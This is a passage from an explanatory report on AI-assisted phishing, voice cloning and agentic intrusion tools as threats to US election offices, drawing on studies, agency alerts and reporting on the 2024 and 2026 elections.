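An attacker who emails a whole office may need only one person to click. If each of *n* people clicks independently with probability *p*, the chance that nobody clicks is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one click is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With the 12 percent rate of the 2024 control email, an office of three has a 32 percent chance of at least one click, because 1 − 0.88³ is about 0.32. With the 54 percent rate of the AI emails, the chance is 90 percent. An office of twenty goes from 92 percent to over 99 percent. The Braunschweig rates give a more modest picture:

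| Test email | Click-through rate | Office of three | Office of twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braunschweig, generic AI email* | 6% | 17% | 71% |
| Braunschweig, personalised AI email | 10% | 27% | 88% |
| 2024 experiment, control email | 12% | 32% | 92% |
| 2024 experiment, AI email | 54% | 90% | over 99% |

*Among employees with public information.

Better phishing emails raise the risk most for the small office, because the large one was already likely to get a click from a mediocre email. Better defence of each person also helps the small office most. If training or a filter halved the 54 percent click rate to 27 percent, the chance of at least one click would fall from 90 to 61 percent in the office of three, while the office of twenty would still be almost certain to get one. At lower click rates the large office benefits too, but the small office's risk always falls by a larger proportion.

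The assumption of independence is unrealistic. Colleagues share habits and training, so their clicks tend to be correlated, which makes it less likely that at least one person clicks than the formula predicts. In a small office, the first person to spot the email can also warn everyone else. But an attacker can try again later.

A click alone does not give an attacker a login. Suppose, for illustration, that one click in five yields a usable password. At a click-through rate of 54 percent, the office of three would then have a 29 percent chance of losing at least one password, and the office of twenty about a 90 percent chance. With the phishing-resistant login that CISA recommended, the attacker could not get in with those passwords alone. But such a login does not stop a malicious file from running on a clerk's computer. Against such files, Czybik and colleagues recommend limiting what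 each account can reach, separating parts of the network and opening risky files in isolation.

### Can listeners recognise a cloned voice?

People are not very good at telling a cloned voice from a real one. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned 220 voices with software from ElevenLabs, whose tools produced the fake Biden recording. They played pairs of clips to 304 people and asked whether the same person was speaking in both, without mentioning that some voices might be AI. Listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80 percent of the time. They rarely made that mistake with two different real people chosen for their similar voices, so they were not just answering "same" to everything.

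A second group of 300 people heard single clips and judged whether each voice was real or AI. They recognised 61 percent of the clones, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. They also mistook about a third of the real voices for AI. Longer clips were easier to judge. Most of the clips lasted only seconds, so people might recognise a clone more often in a long conversation.

*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, November 2026) reported a less impressive result for clones. In the study, which used a newer commercial system, 1,290 listeners judged the voices of 100 public figures. They thought a clone and a real recording came from the same person in 59 percent of responses. For two real recordings of the same person, the figure was only 69 percent, because a person's voice varies from one recording to another, so the clones were only ten percentage points less convincing than a second real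 recording.

A clerk who gets a call has no genuine recording to compare it with, but may know the real person's voice. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* points out that people have detailed memories of the voices of friends and partners, and that a clone that fools a stranger may not fool someone who knows the speaker. In Tang and Groh's study, listeners failed to identify the speaker in 78 percent of trials. A clerk who talks to the same state official every week is probably better protected than a temporary poll worker who has never met the county's elections supervisor. Officials in the 2024 exercises considered that kind of poll worker a plausible target.

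These studies tested how well people recognized voices in recordings. None had an AI call someone, answer questions and ask for a password or other sensitive information. It is therefore unclear how often a cloned voice would succeed in the attack CISA described, especially against an office that calls back on a known number.

### Automated detection and staff training

Language models can also look for phishing. In their 2024 study, Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet how suspicious emails were. It flagged 97.25 percent of 363 phishing emails and none of the legitimate ones. But the test included only 18 legitimate emails, too few to rule out a false alarm rate of around 15 percent. At that rate, an office with hundreds of genuine emails a day would soon ignore the warnings.

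Most of the phishing emails were AI-written, and many had invented recipients. Claude detected all nine of the emails written by human experts but only 81 percent of the everyday phishing emails from online databases. Its stated reasons for suspicion often included the sender's address, a clue that would be missing if the email came from a colleague's hijacked account.

The filter in use at Braunschweig did far worse, flagging one of 3,949 attack emails when the researchers tested it. They had configured it to let their emails through during the experiment itself. Nobody tested a language model on those emails, though one might have caught more. The two results concern different emails, so they don't show how much an election office would gain by switching to a language model.

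The evidence on staff training is mixed. Czybik and colleagues cite several studies that found it effective and several that found little effect, including a 2025 study of phishing training in practice by Grant Ho and colleagues. At Braunschweig, click-through rates were 5.3 and 7.0 percent in two earlier training campaigns and 4.1 percent for the similar generic email in the new experiment. The lower rate may mean that staff had learned something, but more of them may also have been on holiday, and there was no untrained group for comparison. After years of training and a recent warning, 10 percent still clicked on the personalised AI emails.

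Heiding, Lermen and colleagues doubt that ordinary training will be enough, because staff give it little attention and forget much of what they learn, and the material goes out of date quickly (*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, 2026, the journal version of their 2024 study). They suggest using AI to adapt the training to each person. Francia and colleagues recommend teaching people to check requests through a known contact and to report suspicious emails even if they haven't clicked, but they did not test whether this works. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part in the Braunschweig study, advises organisations to assume that personalised phishing will eventually compromise some accounts, and to limit the damage in advance.

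## The verdict that 2024 changed little, and the test of the 2026 midterms

Most reviews of the 2024 vote concluded that AI had made little difference. Real elections are the only way to measure how much attackers gain from AI, because experiments can only show what it might do for them.

### The assessments after the 2024 vote

The day after the election, CISA director Jen Easterly said in a statement that there was "no evidence of any malicious activity that had a material impact" on election infrastructure (CISA, 2024). She had told reporters that the bomb threats, though disruptive, did not stop people from voting, according to PBS News' *Security official reiterates ‘free, fair and safe’ election* (2024). Cait Conley, a senior adviser at CISA, said on election night that generative AI had made it easier for attackers to use cyber tools or run disinformation campaigns, but that it was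 not a "game-changer" for election security (Livesay, 2024, *CISA’s Conley*).

The best figures on attacks against election offices come from the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that ran an information-sharing network for those offices, partly with federal money. Members of the network reported no successful compromise of election infrastructure between 21 October and 6 November, according to its *2024 General Election Incident Reporting Wrap-up* (2024). Phishing fell from 10 percent of Election Day reports in 2020 to 6 percent in 2024, while threats rose from 2 to 14 percent, mostly because of the bomb threats.

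The fall in phishing means very little. Members sent in only about 50 reports that day, according to the Center for Internet Security's *2024 was the Most Cyber-Secure Election to Date* (2024), so 6 percent is about three reports. The center also counted more than 21,000 blocked phishing attempts, but we can't tell from a blocked email whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. The second wave of emailed bomb threats, which reached election offices on 8 and 9 November, had nearly identical wording. That is a small clue that the sender didn't use a chatbot to vary the emails, though it would have taken only seconds.

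The other reviews looked at false content aimed at voters. In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, Stockwell told a UK parliamentary committee in January 2025 that the institute had found no conclusive evidence that AI disinformation meaningfully affected any election result in 2024. There was little of it compared with other false content, and the people who saw it often already agreed with it. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*, the institute found a moderate amount of viral AI disinformation in the US campaign, but far more than in other elections.

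Meta said AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checking partners identified during major elections in 2024, according to Axios' *Elections dodge deepfake threat* (2024). Simon and Altay concluded in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) that traditional sources of influence had overshadowed generative AI.

Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections worldwide. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they found no deceptive intent in 39 of the cases. For each of the other 39, they estimated that similar content would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. The fake Biden robocall, for example, was a fixed recording that a voice impersonator could have made about as easily.

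In 2023, the Brennan Center called AI a major and immediate threat to election offices. Its later review, *Gauging the AI Threat to Free and Fair Elections*, acknowledges that the worst-case scenarios, including AI-assisted attacks on election infrastructure, did not happen. Almost all its examples of harm are deepfakes and other false content aimed at voters, and it predicts larger effects in future elections.

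### Do these findings apply to election offices?

Fact-checkers and journalists can only count what they can see. A phishing email to a county clerk would not appear in Meta's figures or WIRED's database, so a low count of deepfakes is not evidence that AI phishing was rare.

Kapoor and Narayanan's explanations for AI's small effect also don't apply to phishing or fake calls aimed at election officials. They argue that AI makes false content cheaper to produce but no cheaper to distribute, and that misinformation mainly appeals to people who already share its outlook. But an attacker can email a clerk directly without reaching a wider audience, and a clerk of any political view might open a fake invoice. Kapoor and Narayanan set aside four deepfake scams in the database as a different problem, because a more sophisticated fake could make a scam more convincing. Phishing and fake calls to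 officials have more in common with those scams than with propaganda.

The remaining evidence comes from CISA and the Center for Internet Security. If AI had caused a large increase in successful break-ins, some should have come to light. More than 1,000 people took part in the center's online situation room on Election Day, and federal agencies quickly publicised foreign operations that autumn. Officials and voters would also have noticed altered voter records or a results website that stopped working.

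This is a strong argument that there was no wave of damaging attacks. It is weaker against hard-to-detect attacks, such as the theft of a password that the attacker never uses, because offices can only report what they notice, and many have no security staff. CISA's phrase "material impact" also does not rule out minor compromises. If AI made phishing easier, the first effect would probably be more attempts, and nobody published a reliable count of those.

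### AI voice messages in the name of senior officials

In May 2025 the FBI warned that since April, attackers had been posing as senior US officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages. Many of the targets were current or former senior federal or state officials, or their contacts. The attackers built rapport and then, in some cases, sent a malicious link that supposedly moved the conversation to another messaging app. Once in an account, they could use its contact list to approach other officials under a name those officials trusted.

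In an update that December, *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), the FBI traced the activity back to at least 2023. Those impersonated included senior state officials, members of Congress, White House staff and cabinet members. The attackers asked for money transfers, copies of passports, introductions to acquaintances, and authentication codes that gave them the victim's contact list.

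These cases come close to what CISA warned election offices about in January 2024. But the FBI did not say how many people fell for the messages, and it did not mention election officials, though a secretary of state is a senior state official. It described voice messages, not live calls, so the cases don't show that a cloned voice can get through a conversation with a clerk. They do show that an attacker can get past an ordinary two-factor login by talking someone into sending a code. A hardware key prevents this because it doesn't produce a code.

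An election office suffered a much cruder break-in in June 2025. Attackers with suspected links to Iran compromised Arizona's online candidate portal and replaced candidates' photographs with a picture of Ayatollah Khomeini, according to the Arizona Secretary of State's *Day Late and a Dollar Short* (2026). They did not compromise voter registration information or election results. Hackers were vandalising websites this way long before generative AI.

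### Less federal help

A few months before the Arizona attack, the secretary of state's office had written to ask what federal assistance would remain, and got no answer. In March 2025 the Trump administration had announced a $10 million cut to two cybersecurity initiatives, one dedicated to helping state and local election officials. CISA put on leave more than a dozen people who had worked on elections, and the FBI disbanded its task force on foreign influence operations, Firstpost reported.

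The Department of Homeland Security also stopped funding the Center for Internet Security's election network. The network could then no longer pass information between members in real time, but it sent updated reports every two hours, according to Governing. The center began charging for membership. The federal government continued to share its threat information with the center.

The administration's fiscal 2027 budget proposal would eliminate CISA's election security programme (Route Fifty, *Hackers are already laying groundwork to disrupt the 2026 midterms, research says*, 2026). CISA offered renewed support before the midterms, but some officials said it came too late to help them prepare (DiMolfetta, *Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep*, 2026). Some states had started building their own defence networks (Johnson, *States are building their own election defense networks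 as federal support evaporates*, 2026). However, 75 percent of local officials in a Brennan Center survey said their state or local government had given them no extra resources to make up for the federal cuts (*Survey Finds Election Officials Remain Concerned About Safety, Lack of Government Support*, 2026).

Election offices still had better defences than in 2016. The federal government spent more than $1 billion on election technology between 2018 and 2024, according to the Brennan Center's *Election Officials Have Been Preparing for AI Cyberattacks* (2026), and most states have adopted the recommended protections for voter registration databases, such as multifactor authentication for every user. Nearly all votes now have a paper record, up from three-quarters in 2016.

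The cuts leave offices more exposed to all attackers, whether or not they use AI. They also make 2024 and 2026 harder to compare, because a rise in successful attacks could be due to weaker defences, and a drop in detected attacks could be due to fewer people looking for them.

### What officials reported in 2025 and 2026

The Brennan Center surveyed 834 local election officials in January and February 2026. Sixty-three percent were concerned that AI would make their job more difficult or dangerous, and 74 percent said the same about false election information online. But the share who said they had experienced threats, harassment or abuse fell from 38 percent in 2025 to 32 percent. Fourteen percent had been threatened, the same share as in 2024, and about two thirds of those officials had received a threat in person.

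These figures don't suggest that AI has increased harassment overall. They can't rule out that it has made some of the harassment worse, because the Brennan Center did not report how much of it involved AI. The officials' concern was about what AI might do, not what had already happened to them. Sixteen percent of them used AI at work, twice the share in 2025.

### Warnings before the midterms

In April 2026 the Federal Voting Assistance Program, a Defense Department office that helps service members and Americans abroad to vote, warned election officials about phishing emails that posed as its newsletter. The emails contained links meant to collect information or install unauthorised software, according to the program's notice, *Phishing Campaign Impersonating FVAP.gov* (2026), which does not mention AI. Like the fake invoices of 2021, a fake newsletter from a familiar sender doesn't take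 much skill to write.

The security company Check Point found that about 1,300 website addresses registered in January 2026 contained the word "election" and about 2,957 contained "vote", according to PBS News' *Why a surge of election-related websites could spell rising cyber threats* (2026). Attackers can use such addresses for fake login pages, but campaigns and civic groups also register them in an election year, so the count doesn't measure attacks. Check Point also cited recent ransomware attacks on Winona County, Minnesota, and Foster City, California, and warned that an attack on a local government can delay public announcements even if it doesn't affect election operations.

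Companies' reports on foreign states still seemed to focus more on persuasion than on break-ins. *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* (Tisler, 2026) used threat reports from technology firms and independent monitors to describe how foreign adversaries were changing their tactics. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that people involved in election security said in October that AI was giving foreign operatives cheaper ways to produce and spread deceptive messages while federal cooperation with states and industry weakened.

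On 15 October the FBI (2026) published a notice about threats to election workers. It listed phone calls, emails, social media posts and in-person statements as ways that people make threats, and did not mention AI. Another FBI notice from the same day, *Scammers Exploit 2026 U.S. Midterm Election to Perpetrate Multiple Fraud Schemes* (2026), warned that scammers use AI to impersonate candidates, campaigns and government entities. One scheme imitates an election office but targets voters, telling them that they are not registered and sending them to a fake state registration page.

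A day later, the FBI and CISA jointly warned election officials, candidates and campaigns about phishing. They said "super intelligence" could make it more effective, according to EconoTimes' *FBI, CISA Warn of AI Cyber Threats Ahead of US Midterms* (2026). Since autumn 2026, many federal documents have used this term to mean artificial intelligence, not AI beyond human ability. Mchunu's self-published summary, *Election Officials Flagged as High-Value Targets in New Federal Cyber Alert* (2026), adds that phishing through encrypted chat apps had increased over the past year. EconoTimes describes what attackers might do with AI but no particular attack on an election office.

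That same week, election officials were dealing with a physical threat. Someone had sent more than 100 suspicious letters to officials around the country, and those that reached Louisiana and Oklahoma contained white powder, according to Votebeat's *More than 100 suspicious letters sent to election officials* (2026).

### The vote on 3 November 2026

Election Day was mostly routine. *Voting Experts Feared “Chaos” on Election Day. So Far, It Hasn't Materialized* (Fifield and Elkind, 2026) described an anxious run-up, but much of the anxiety was about the federal government, which had threatened to prosecute election officials, send agents to the polls and seize voting machines.

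An election security center reported limited threats overall, though a bomb threat briefly forced voters at one Ohio polling place to vote outdoors (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims*). In New York and Florida, ordinary equipment problems led to unfounded claims that Democrats were interfering with the vote.

One election office reported failed attempts to hack its online services, and a state office saw five spikes in traffic to its website for finding ballot drop boxes (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Election office reports failed attempts to hack its online services*). Such spikes can come from denial-of-service attacks or, on Election Day, from voters looking for a drop box. By 9:30 that evening, analysts had received no reports of a foreign influence operation.

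No AI-assisted break-in at an election office or AI impersonation of an election official seems to have come to light in the weeks around the vote. This is weaker evidence than the similar result for 2024, because the reporting network had lost its federal funding. Incidents may also still emerge, since the FBI took time to confirm the two county breaches of 2016.

### Agentic offensive frameworks

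During 2026, concern shifted from AI that writes messages to AI that breaks into computer systems. In April, Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Mythos, could find software vulnerabilities better than expert researchers, and gave access only to selected companies and infrastructure operators. The Brennan Center called the model a wake-up call but no reason to panic, saying that attacks using such AI would differ from earlier ones only in degree and that the protections built since 2016 would still work against them.

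By the autumn, attackers were using agentic offensive frameworks, software in which AI agents carry out stages of a computer intrusion. A person sets the goal in ordinary language, and the agents turn it into commands and adapt when an attempt fails. An attack can therefore go from scouting a network to stealing its data with little human involvement.

CISA's 30 November alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), reports that the agency's staff had responded to numerous incidents involving these tools at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. According to CISA, the tools let attackers work faster, go after more organisations and try more ways in, but do not change attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities they target.

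This is close to CISA's 2024 forecast that generative AI would amplify existing risks without creating new ones. That forecast was mostly about chatbots, cloned voices and fake images, whereas in 2026 CISA was describing attacks it had dealt with, by software that can do much of a hacker's work. Its advice had changed little: using phishing-resistant logins, installing updates promptly, giving each account only the access it needs, and separating parts of the network.

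But a large enough change in speed and scale can matter as much as a new technique. *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that Canadian officials dealt with cases in which attackers gained privileged access to a target's cloud systems less than three hours after choosing it. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), published on 5 December, recommends that organisations set their systems to cut off stolen logins and infected machines automatically, and have staff review the activity afterwards. A county office with one part-time employee would struggle to set this up on its own.

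The FBI has also said that one of the tools, Artex, lets people with little technical skill attack many targets at once. Small election offices used to have some protection because they were rarely worth a skilled hacker's time. They lose much of that protection if an attack takes hardly any skilled work.

Neither CISA nor the FBI named an election office among the victims. Greig lists recent breaches at the departments of Defense, Treasury and Justice, the CIA, ODNI and other bodies, none of which runs elections. He does not attribute every breach to these tools. Security firms told Reuters they had seen 30 to 100 percent more breaches over the past month than a year earlier, but that figure covers all kinds of customers and attacks.

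An election office could still be among the state and local victims that CISA did not name. The FBI dates the attacks back to at least October, so they overlapped with the midterms, and many election offices share networks and IT staff with a county government that might have been hit. Some offices will also soon have to pay for software that monitors their computers for signs of a break-in. The Center for Internet Security currently provides it for free, but federal funding ended in October 2025 and current members will lose the free service after 31 December 2026, according to its *Election Security Tools & Resources*.
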